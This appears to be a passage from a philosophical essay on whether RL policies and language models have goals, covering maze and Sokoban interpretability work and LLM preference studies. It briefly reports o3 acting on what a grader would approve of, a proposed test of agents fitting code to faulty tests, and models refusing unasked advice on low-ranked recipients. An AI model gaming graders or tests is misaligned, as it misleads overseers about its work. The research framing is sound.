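where Q is the old estimate, R the immediate reward, Q′ the estimate for the best action in the next state, and γ a discount for delay. Suppose that picking up a key earns nothing and opening a chest with it earns 10, that γ is 0.9, and that each adjustment closes half the gap. All estimates start at zero. After one round, the estimate for the chest is 5 and the estimate for the key is still zero. After the second, the key's estimate rises to 2.25, because the key leads to the chest. AlexNet cannot learn anything of this sort, because its labels have no effect on which picture it receives next.

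The example also suggests how the policy in the maze might have come to collect useless keys. Its training method was different but also passed credit back to earlier steps, and in mazes with few keys, nearly every key it collected did help it earn reward. On Butlin's account, the policy's outputs still have the goal of greater reward, so the policy is pursuing that goal badly. Langosco and colleagues say it has learned to pursue keys. Their description is more useful for predicting what it will do in a new maze.

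Butlin accepts that a system's training history matters even when behaviour does not differ. He says that if a second network were trained by supervised learning to copy everything DQN does, DQN would have goals but the copy would not, because the copy's training did not depend on the consequences of its actions. He takes the same view of language models that have learned only to predict the next word, since their outputs during training do not affect their later inputs. Training by reward could then gradually turn such a model into an agent, and fixing its weights afterwards would not undo this.

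The copy of DQN raises the same difficulty as the accidental double of the falcon, because its different history does not help predict how it will play. Butlin also does not intend his account to distinguish an animal that acts for a goal from one that acts out of habit. A policy could have a goal in his sense and still consist entirely of reflexes.

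## Whether policies trained by reinforcement contain a goal

Whether a trained policy is a set of reflexes depends on how it gets from the input to the action. Having a response to each situation it meets is not enough to make it one, because a rule can describe Romeo's behaviour too.

Suppose two robots cross an 8-by-8 grid to the top right corner. One looks up its move in a table with an entry for each of the 64 squares. The other stores the column and row of a target, moves sideways until it reaches that column, and then moves up or down. If the table lists the same moves, the robots take identical paths from every square. To send them to the bottom left corner instead, an engineer has to change all 64 entries in the table, but only two numbers in the other robot. Those two numbers specify the goal, and changing them doesn't affect the robot's ability to find its way to a target.

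A wall would stop both robots, since neither has information about how to get around it. So the things to look for inside a trained policy are a state that specifies the end and information about what different actions would lead to. A network's weights aren't labelled, but researchers can record and edit its activations, the numbers it computes to turn an input into an action.

### Editing the position of the cheese

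In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes ran to that corner and ignored the cheese, much as the CoinRun figure ran past the coin. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the route to the cheese split from the route to the corner, and the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them.

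The researchers could predict the outcome with 82.4 per cent accuracy from three distances. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the outcome even after they accounted for the number of steps. A mouse that planned its route should respond to the number of steps, since walls can make nearby cheese a long walk away. This part of the mouse's behaviour looks more like a reflex that a stronger stimulus is more likely to trigger.

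About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like a map of the maze. In 11 of them, high values marked the position of the cheese. Without retraining the network, Mini and colleagues changed just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage, setting a point in one of these 11 channels to 5.5. The mouse then often headed for the corresponding part of the maze instead of the cheese. They also replaced the 11 channels with values from other mazes. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the values came from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, and in 11 per cent when they came from one with the cheese in the same place.

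Editing the network gave only partial control over the mouse. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, aimed the mouse at each square in turn, and calculated the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct path. In small mazes this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every step had these probabilities, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong turn only 1.3 per cent and 2.6 per cent of the time, respectively. Moving real cheese to the square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

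Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representing a goal. Their edits rule out a simple table of moves, because changing one entry in a table would affect the mouse in only one situation. But an edit to the apparent position of the cheese may work like a missile's decoy, changing what the mouse detects without changing its goal. When Mini and colleagues copied in values from a maze where the cheese was far from the top right-hand corner, the mouse ignored the false cheese, as it often ignores real cheese there. A set of reflexes that responded to cheese would produce the same result. Better evidence of a goal would be an edit that made the mouse look for something else while the network still registered where the cheese was.

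A network may not use a position that can be decoded from its activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that had to find its way across a grid. Researchers decoded a map of the grid from the model's activations. They then replaced the activations in one layer at a time with those from a version of the grid where the agent or its goal was elsewhere and a different move was correct. The model's move never changed in 456 runs, whereas the earlier edit redirected the mouse. Because they left the other layers intact, the model may have recovered the original position from those layers.

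### Plans for pushing boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so an early mistake, such as pushing one into the wrong corner, can make the level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had trained on 250 million moves in levels with four boxes and four targets. The training was "model-free", meaning the system had no separate component for predicting what its actions would do. The network keeps a memory from one move to the next and does three rounds of computation before each move.

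Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result. To look for such sequences, they trained small classifiers, called probes, on the 32 activations that one layer of the network has for each square. One probe predicted whether the agent would ever push a box off that square again and, if so, in which direction. Another predicted the agent's movements. Both did far better than similar probes that received only the picture of the level, so they were not just solving the puzzle themselves.

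When the predicted pushes are drawn on the board, they form routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network first forms an obvious route that will not work, then replaces it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five moves before starting, its routes predicted its later actions more accurately. These observations suggest that the network evaluates its plans, although the examples of revised routes are only a selection.

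Bush and colleagues also tested whether the routes affect behaviour. They built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long path for a box. They edited the activations to mark the squares on the short path as "never" and to mark the start of the long path with the direction the agent or the box would take along it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long path.

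| What the edit redirected | Success with the probes' edits | Success with random edits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's path | 90 to 99 per cent | 28 to 34 per cent |
| A box's path | 56 to 81 per cent | 4 to 32 per cent |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. Random edits of the agent's path succeeded surprisingly often, but the gap is still large and would be hard to explain if the routes had no effect on the agent's moves.

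Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a similar network produces its routes. Some of its channels each stand for one direction, and a high value at a square means that a box there will go that way. The network builds a route in several steps:

1. It places short segments of path next to the boxes and the targets.
2. In each round of computation, fixed patterns of weights extend these segments by a few squares, forwards from a box and backwards from a target.
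3. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. If two paths compete for the same box, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly wiped the memory of the 59 channels that hold these paths, and the share of levels the agent solved dropped by 57.6 per cent. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, whereas wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when the researchers made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong. They found the same kinds of mechanism in four other networks.

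They also claim that the earlier probes found a predictive representation, not a causal one. This is too harsh, because edits based on those probes did redirect the agent. In their own comparison, probe-based edits changed a box's next move as intended in 82.5 per cent of cases, compared with 86.3 per cent for the path channels. The difference was much larger for the agent's own movements, where the rates were 20.7 and 53.2 per cent.

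In the Sokoban network, paths spread from a target much as the acid spread from the exit of the droplet's maze. But the acid marked the route in the liquid around the droplet, while the network marks it internally, for pushes it has not yet made. Bush and colleagues also give examples in which the network changes its plan when walls appear or disappear during a level. The objection that the surroundings contain the route therefore does not apply to this network, and the network is not a bundle of reflexes from situations to moves.

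Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a "mesa-optimiser", a learned system that pursues a goal of its own by internal reasoning. The network does reason internally, but there is less evidence about the goal. When Bush and colleagues edited a plan, the boxes still ended up on the targets, so the edit had changed the means but not the end. The network also seems to prefer shorter paths, but this does not appear inside it as a preference. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, yet Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels do not record how long a path is. The network usually picks the shorter path because its two ends meet sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

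The network's pursuit of targets could work in a similar way, if it consists only of starting paths at targets. Taufeeque and colleagues do liken the values in the path channels to estimates of reward, since targets contribute positive values and obstacles negative ones. An obvious next experiment would be to reduce one target's contribution and see whether the agent leaves that target empty when the box could go to another.

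### When the reward becomes worthless

That experiment would be a version of outcome devaluation, a test psychologists use on rats. Its logic is easier to follow in a two-step program. Suppose a robot starts in a corridor. If it goes left, it reaches a room where taking the cheese earns 10 points. If it goes right, it can take some nuts worth 6 points. A reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its value.

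One version of the robot stores a value for each action. After enough practice, these values are 10 for taking the cheese, 0.9 × 10 = 9 for going left, 6 for taking the nuts and 5.4 for going right. The other version stores a model in which left leads to cheese worth 10 and right leads to nuts worth 6. It calculates the same 9 and 5.4 each time it is in the corridor, so both robots go left.

An experimenter now puts each robot directly into the cheese room ten times, and the cheese gives no reward. If each visit halves the learned value of the cheese, that value falls from 10 to about 0.01 in both robots. The experimenter then returns them to the corridor. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of how brains and machines predict what follows from their actions, describes a two-step experiment with the same order of learning, relearning and test.

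| Robot | Value of going left | Value of going right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With stored action values | 9 | 5.4 | Left |
| With a model | 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.01 | 5.4 | Right |

The robot with stored values heads for cheese it has already found worthless, because nothing that happened in the cheese room changed the value of going left. If it is still learning, one wasted trip reduces that value to about 4.5, and it goes right the next time. If its developers have switched off learning, it goes left every time.

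Daw explains in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search* that this kind of learning can produce sequences of actions by reinforcement and chaining, without search. The 9 is left over from such a chain. It records that going left used to be rewarded, but not that the reward was cheese, so new information about cheese can't change it.

Stored action values contain more than a habit needs, although many researchers use them to model habit. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points out that these values are still expectations of future reward, and it uses a separate measure for the strength of habits. An agent with stored values can compare two actions by how much reward it expects from each, but it does not link either action to a particular outcome.

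A policy that plans can still fail the test. If the value of cheese were among a planner's fixed weights, the robot would keep planning routes to the cheese even after repeatedly finding it worthless. To pass, a policy must be able to predict the outcomes of its actions, and the value it assigns to those outcomes must be able to change after training. The value could be part of the input, as when someone tells the robot each morning what the cheese is worth.

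The Sokoban network can adjust its means but not its end. It responds when a change in the walls alters what its pushes can achieve, much as a rat can respond when pressing a lever stops bringing food. But once its weights are fixed, it cannot learn that putting boxes on targets no longer brings reward.

### Whether a frozen policy still has a goal

Butlin argues that reinforcement learning can produce agents, and his argument does not depend on planning. Dretske's account requires that an inner state comes to control behaviour because of what it indicates, which would make even AlexNet an agent when it labels a picture of a panda. Butlin therefore also requires a system to have learned its outputs because they lead to later reward.

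The robot learns to go left in the corridor even though it gets no reward there, so it qualifies with or without a model. Monte Carlo control, a method that averages the total reward that followed each action without recording where the action led, also qualifies. A program that only learns which of several slot machines pays best does not qualify, because its choices do not affect the situation it faces next.

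One reply is that in these cases the learning is directed at reward but the finished policy is not. While the robot is learning, a wasted trip makes it less likely to go left again, but once its developers freeze its weights, wasted trips no longer change its policy. Butlin discusses a similar view, on which agents are systems that can learn in the right way, so a system stops being an agent once it can no longer learn. He finds this view somewhat attractive but prefers to define agents as systems that perform actions, and actions as outputs with the right kind of cause. A frozen robot still turns left because turning left led to reward, so by his definition it still acts.

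He is right that an agent need not be learning while it acts. A chess player who learns nothing during a game is still trying to win it, but the player can also work out where a move will lead, which the robot with stored values never could. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) uses the term "causal retention" for a frozen system's ability to answer questions about what would happen if someone intervened, and treats this ability as depending on what the system retained from learning beyond the behaviour it acquired. A planner with frozen weights keeps most of this ability, because it can still compare the consequences of its actions.

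This suggests a better version of the reply, that a frozen policy has a goal only if something in it still connects its actions with an outcome. Butlin rejects accounts based on reasoning at the moment of action, partly because they don't easily distinguish DQN, the Atari-playing program, from AlexNet, since neither reasons much before producing an output. But once training is over, the two may be more alike than he allows. Both turn an image into a list of numbers and select the highest, and they differ mainly in what they were trained to estimate.

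His own view has an odder result. He holds that planning with a model supplied by a programmer is not enough for agency, because it involves no learning. A hand-written program that searches for the best way to push each box would therefore have no goal, while a frozen table of averages from Monte Carlo control would have one. But if someone blocks a corridor in the level, the program will search for another route to the target, while the table will give the same answer unless training included that obstacle.

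## Whether language models act for the outcomes they say they prefer

A frozen table of actions can't adapt to a newly blocked corridor, but a program built on a language model can often read an error message, work out what went wrong and try something else. A language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict the next word of a text and then to give useful answers. People credit these models with desires mainly because the models choose consistently when asked which of two outcomes they prefer, and because programs built on them pursue assigned tasks through many steps. Neither behavior guarantees the other, since a model might rank outcomes without acting to bring them about.

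### A party on file

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that "language agents" have desires on most theories of desire. A language agent is a language model inside a larger program. The program stores observations, plans and goals as written sentences, and passes the relevant ones to the model when the agent has to choose an action. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited other residents, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans.

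Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for the agent's desire is the stored sentence that states it. That sentence meets the requirement of the action-based theory of desire because it disposes the agent to act in ways that would bring about a party if its recorded observations were true. The agent also has the desire under Dennett's intentional stance, since little besides the party connects the conversations it had that day. If desire is defined by a tendency to feel pleasure, however, the agent has no desires unless it can be conscious.

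The sentence also does well on the four tests for a represented goal. For example, the party might never happen, and a programmer could change the party to a bicycle race without changing anything else. But a language model has learned from many stories about people planning parties, so it could produce the usual next step without working out what that step would lead to. An experimenter could check this by telling the agent that everyone it invites will stay away. If it wants guests, it should stop inviting people, just as Dickinson's briefly trained rats pressed a lever less when pressing it delayed their sugar.

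### Consistent rankings

In Smallville, a programmer wrote the goal down. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for preferences that nobody had written down. They used a method that Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025 and applied it to seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each model chose between many pairs of outcomes. Some outcomes were numbers of lives saved, among people of a certain religion or nationality or among animals of a certain species, and others were government policies. The method gives each outcome i an average utility uᵢ and a variance σᵢ². The probability of choosing i over j is then

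Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If both variances are 1, a model chooses the better outcome about 76 per cent of the time when the utilities differ by 1, and about 98 per cent when they differ by 3.

Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to 95 per cent of the pairs, and these predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices in the other 5 per cent. The models almost always preferred saving more members of a group to saving fewer. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the work, adds that the developers probably did not intend some of the preferences, such as rating people from sub-Saharan Africa well above people from Western Europe.

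Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found similar consistency in five other models. For each model, they made two rankings of possible donation recipients, one from the model's choices between pairs and one by asking it for a complete ranking. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 in every model.

Consistent answers to one kind of question may not carry over to another. Palmer and co-authors (2026), in research for the Federal Reserve, report that most models favour equal splits when they divide money, but shift towards taking the larger payoff when the social context is hidden. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to standard preference questions with their moves in strategic games. The models gave much more weight to the environment and to the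 other player's payoff in their answers than in their moves.

### Essays for pandas

Zhou and Ackerman used the ranked outcomes as prizes. Each model wrote persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and said a sponsor would pay for an outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the model's piece won. One version of the prompt named an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other named one from the bottom third. Three other language models then judged which piece was better without seeing the prizes.

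Zhou and Ackerman made three further comparisons to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect the differences. In one, they urged the models to try as hard as possible. In another, they called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled". In the third, they offered a harmful prize, such as research into weapons that target an ethnic group, and compared the results with those of a competition without a prize.

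| What the prompt contained | Share of wins, ties excluded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred prize, against a low-ranked one | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6% |
| An exhortation, against none | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8% |
| "World-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7% |
| A harmful prize, against no prize | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3% |

Exhortation reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while offering a preferred prize did so in none. The strength of the preference also made little difference. The preferred prize's win rate rose by an estimated 0.0040 for each extra unit of utility between the two prizes (95 per cent interval −0.0123 to 0.0203). The gaps ranged from 0.31 to 4.23, so by this estimate the win rate would be only 1.6 percentage points higher at the largest gap than at the smallest, or 8 points higher at the top of the interval. The results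 are therefore compatible with a modest effect, but not with one as large as that of exhortation.

One might explain this result by saying that effort costs a language model nothing. Suppose that extra effort raises the chance of winning from q₀ to q₁, that the prize is worth V, and that the effort costs C. The effort is worthwhile if

(q₁ − q₀)V > C.

People work harder for a larger prize because work is tiring. If C is zero, any prize worth having justifies the best possible work, and a better prize can't improve on that. But the models were not doing their best, because the exhortation improved their work even though both versions already offered a good prize, the funding of treatment at a children's hospital. Even a prize of 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition without a prize.

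An experimenter could instead give a model a fixed number of steps to divide between two jobs, each with its own prize, so that working more on one job would leave fewer steps for the other. A model that acts to get the prize it prefers should use more steps on the job with that prize.

Some evidence suggests that the models respond to outcomes they rank low. In the 10 per cent of pairs with the largest preference gaps, the preferred prize won 57.3 per cent of the time. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, this advantage came entirely from the policies, and the models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked low, not better for those they ranked high. A wish to prevent something is also a desire, so this deserves its own experiment.

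### Whether the prizes seemed real

A reader of the post objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful prizes had changed the models' work even though they appeared in the same prompts. He added that when the models wrote out their reasoning, they seldom showed suspicion and more often treated the competition as real.

The reply about harmful prizes is weaker than it looks, because the change could be a reflex, like blinking at an object behind glass. Training models to refuse harmful requests may have taught them to write hesitantly in response to words such as "bioweapons", whether or not they treat the prize as real. The models' written reasoning is better evidence against disbelief. Most of the experiment ran without it, but preferred prizes also failed to improve the essays when the models reasoned first, so disbelief is an unlikely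 explanation for those runs.

A more serious concern is that the prompt included instructions to focus solely on the essay topic and not to mention the competition, which could lead an obedient model to ignore the prize. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may also hide their preferences. Similarly, a conscientious translator does equally good work for a charity she admires and one she doesn't. The comparison is less convincing because urging the models to try did make a difference, and a conscientious translator should not need to be urged.

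Another reader asked how people would behave in the same competition, which Zhou and Ackerman did not test. A person who would much rather save 60 pandas than one jellyfish might write the same essay for either. The result therefore shows that these rankings hardly affect the models' writing, but not that the models differ from people in this way.

### Choosing a task and doing it well

A third reader cited *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) as evidence that preferences do drive behaviour. In it, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues had five older models, including GPT-4o, rate their motivation to do various tasks from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, they told each model to choose one of two tasks and then do it. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher than the other on average. But they stopped the model as soon as it announced its choice,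 so the experiment recorded only another answer about which task it preferred.

Nahum and colleagues also had the models do the tasks one at a time, and the ratings correlated with the quality of the work at between 0.33 and 0.41. Ackerman suggested in reply that this may be because the ratings predict how well the work will go. The tasks included counting to a billion and physical actions that a language model cannot perform, and a low rating for one of these could reflect only that the model can't do it. Ackerman also pointed out that he and Zhou had kept the task the same and changed only the outcome.

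Promises of reward had mixed effects. An offer of $1,000 made models more likely to choose a task, but encouraging prompts improved the work of only some models. Models did worse when told that a task was probably too hard, but that prompt also said there was "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction not to try. The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to, since both found that telling a model how hard to try had a more reliable effect than offering it a reward.

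Slama and colleagues found that preferences predicted some kinds of behaviour much better than others. When a user asked which of two recipients to give money to, the models' advice matched their rankings almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But this question is nearly the same as asking which recipient the model prefers. More interestingly, all five models refused more often to advise on recipients they ranked low, though nobody had asked them to refuse.

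The effect nearly disappeared when the models answered reading questions and each correct answer would earn money for a recipient. One model got 89.5 per cent right for its favourite recipients and 88.9 per cent for its least favourite. Another showed a similar difference, a third did slightly worse for recipients it preferred, and two showed no clear effect. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, but they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

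### Goals that come from a prompt

Models may pursue an assigned task even if they do not work for an offered prize. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point to coding agents, which are language agents that divide a software task into parts, write code across several files, run tests, and change the plan when it fails.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a program read dates from a spreadsheet. If its first fix fails, the agent may try to install a library that handles dates, and if it has no internet connection, it may write its own. These are different kinds of action, because the agent could still write code if it lost its connection. If it writes its own library because it has learned that the connection is down, it meets even the stricter reading of means-variability, which requires choosing an action that would work.

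Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless leave open whether such agents have desires, because the user sets the goal, the agents keep no memory between sessions, and their behaviour may come from a patchwork of training and instructions rather than one coherent set of aims. The lack of memory seems the least important of these doubts, since people who cannot form new memories still want things. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious problem, because a small change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently. In response, they suggest that each session might be a separate agent with its own desires, or that every session might serve one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user.

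A goal supplied by a prompt resembles a thermostat's set point, because the user chooses it and can change it with a sentence. Unlike a thermostat, though, a coding agent combines the goal with information about how to achieve it. The source of a goal also doesn't determine whose goal it is. If a woman asks her brother to buy milk, the goal comes from her, but he looks for another shop when the first is closed. He does this because he wants to help her, so the example leaves open whether anything in the model corresponds to that want.

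Højmark and colleagues' experiment on o3 suggests that, late in training, one model acted on what it thought a grader would approve of. A general aim of following the prompt would also explain much of the essay experiment, because an exhortation is a request for better work, whereas the offer of a prize only describes what would follow from it. Testing a coding agent could help to distinguish this general aim from the aim of completing the assigned task. Suppose the agent's tests contain a mistake, and the files include a note that the user cares only about a correct program. An agent that aims just to pass the tests will write code to fit the mistake, but one that aims to satisfy the user will report it.

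Calling a model "world-class" improved its work, even though this added no instruction. This fits the view that a language model writes what a certain character would write, by default a helpful assistant. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B for an internal state that tracks how much the current character prefers a task. They found a pattern of activations that predicted the default assistant's choices. They then edited Gemma's activations, adding the pattern to the words of one task and subtracting it from those of another. The probability that Gemma chose a task rose from about 1 to 99 per cent as they went from strongly subtracting the pattern from that task to strongly adding it.

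When a prompt gave Gemma an evil character, the same pattern began to score harmful tasks above harmless ones. The evil character's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, but the pattern still predicted them at 0.24. Gemma therefore seems to use some of the same machinery to evaluate tasks for different characters, though how it ranks the tasks depends on the character. This is better evidence of an inner preference than the edits to the maze-solving mouse, because the pattern follows how the character values a task and not just what the task is. Editing the pattern in Gemma changed which task it chose, but this does not show that the pattern would make it work harder for an outcome.

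An actor who plays Romeo has wants of his own, and he will leave the stage if the theatre catches fire. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign that a language model has preferences that stay the same whichever character it plays. If it has none, the character's preferences are the only ones the running model has, and it seems simplest to attribute them to the model for as long as it plays that character. A change of character would then change the model's preferences without making it a different model, just as turning a thermostat's dial from 20 to 15 changes its target temperature without making it a different thermostat.

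Someone might still object that the model follows its prompt the way a person acts on a compulsion. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* proposes two theories of how genuine desires differ from compulsions. Both suggest that AI systems can have genuine desires if they can have desires at all.

### Verdicts on three systems

The table shows how the earlier views apply to the Sokoban network, a coding agent like the one in the example, and a model that writes for a prize it ranked highly. Each column states the goal in question.

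| View | Sokoban network: boxes on targets | Coding agent: the assigned task | Essay writer: the preferred prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasticity and persistence are enough | Yes. It solves many layouts and replans when walls change. | Yes. It can start from different programs and recover from failed tests. | No. Its work hardly changes with the prize. |
| A sensor must control a separate supply of energy | Yes. The picture of the board controls moves that electricity powers. | Yes. Test results control its next step. | No. Nothing tells it how close it is to winning. |
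| The system must find a way round obstacles | Doubtful. It finds new routes, but only by pushing boxes. | Yes. It can write its own code if it can't install any. | No. It had a way to improve its chances and did not use it. |
| The system must represent the goal | Partly. It represents routes, but nobody has found a separate goal state. | Yes. The instruction can go unfulfilled, and it combines with information about means. | No. The model may represent a preference, but this does not guide its writing. |
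| Selection must have favoured the end | Yes, if training counts as selection. | Indirectly. Training favoured doing assigned tasks in general. | Probably not. Training is unlikely to have rewarded winning such prizes. |
| The end must serve the system itself | No. The network does not depend on the boxes. | No. The user benefits. | No. The pandas benefit. |
| Goal-directedness comes in degrees | Moderate. It handles many layouts, but changing its target would be hard. | High. It copes with many kinds of failure, and a sentence changes its target. | Close to zero. The preferred prize won 51.2 per cent of decided pairs. |
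| A goal must help observers to predict behaviour | Yes. "It wants the boxes on the targets" covers many different routes. | Yes. The task predicts more than a list of past commands would. | No. The prize barely helps to predict which essay is better. |
| Desire is a disposition to do what one believes will bring something about | Only if its routes count as beliefs. | Yes, if its stored information counts as belief. | No. It did not do what would have raised its chances. |

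The verdicts on the coding agent apply to the whole program, not to the network alone. The network predicts what comes next in a text, and it receives the result of a failed test only because the surrounding program runs the test and adds the result to the text. Without this loop, the network could still produce a correction, but it would receive no information about whether the correction had worked.

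The historical verdict on the coding agent also needs explaining, because training may never have included a request to read dates from this user's spreadsheet. Under Millikan's second condition, a thing can get its function from whatever produced it. If training gave the network the function of doing what users ask, and the network does this by forming a plan for each request, then this plan has the function of getting the dates read, even if no earlier plan did that.
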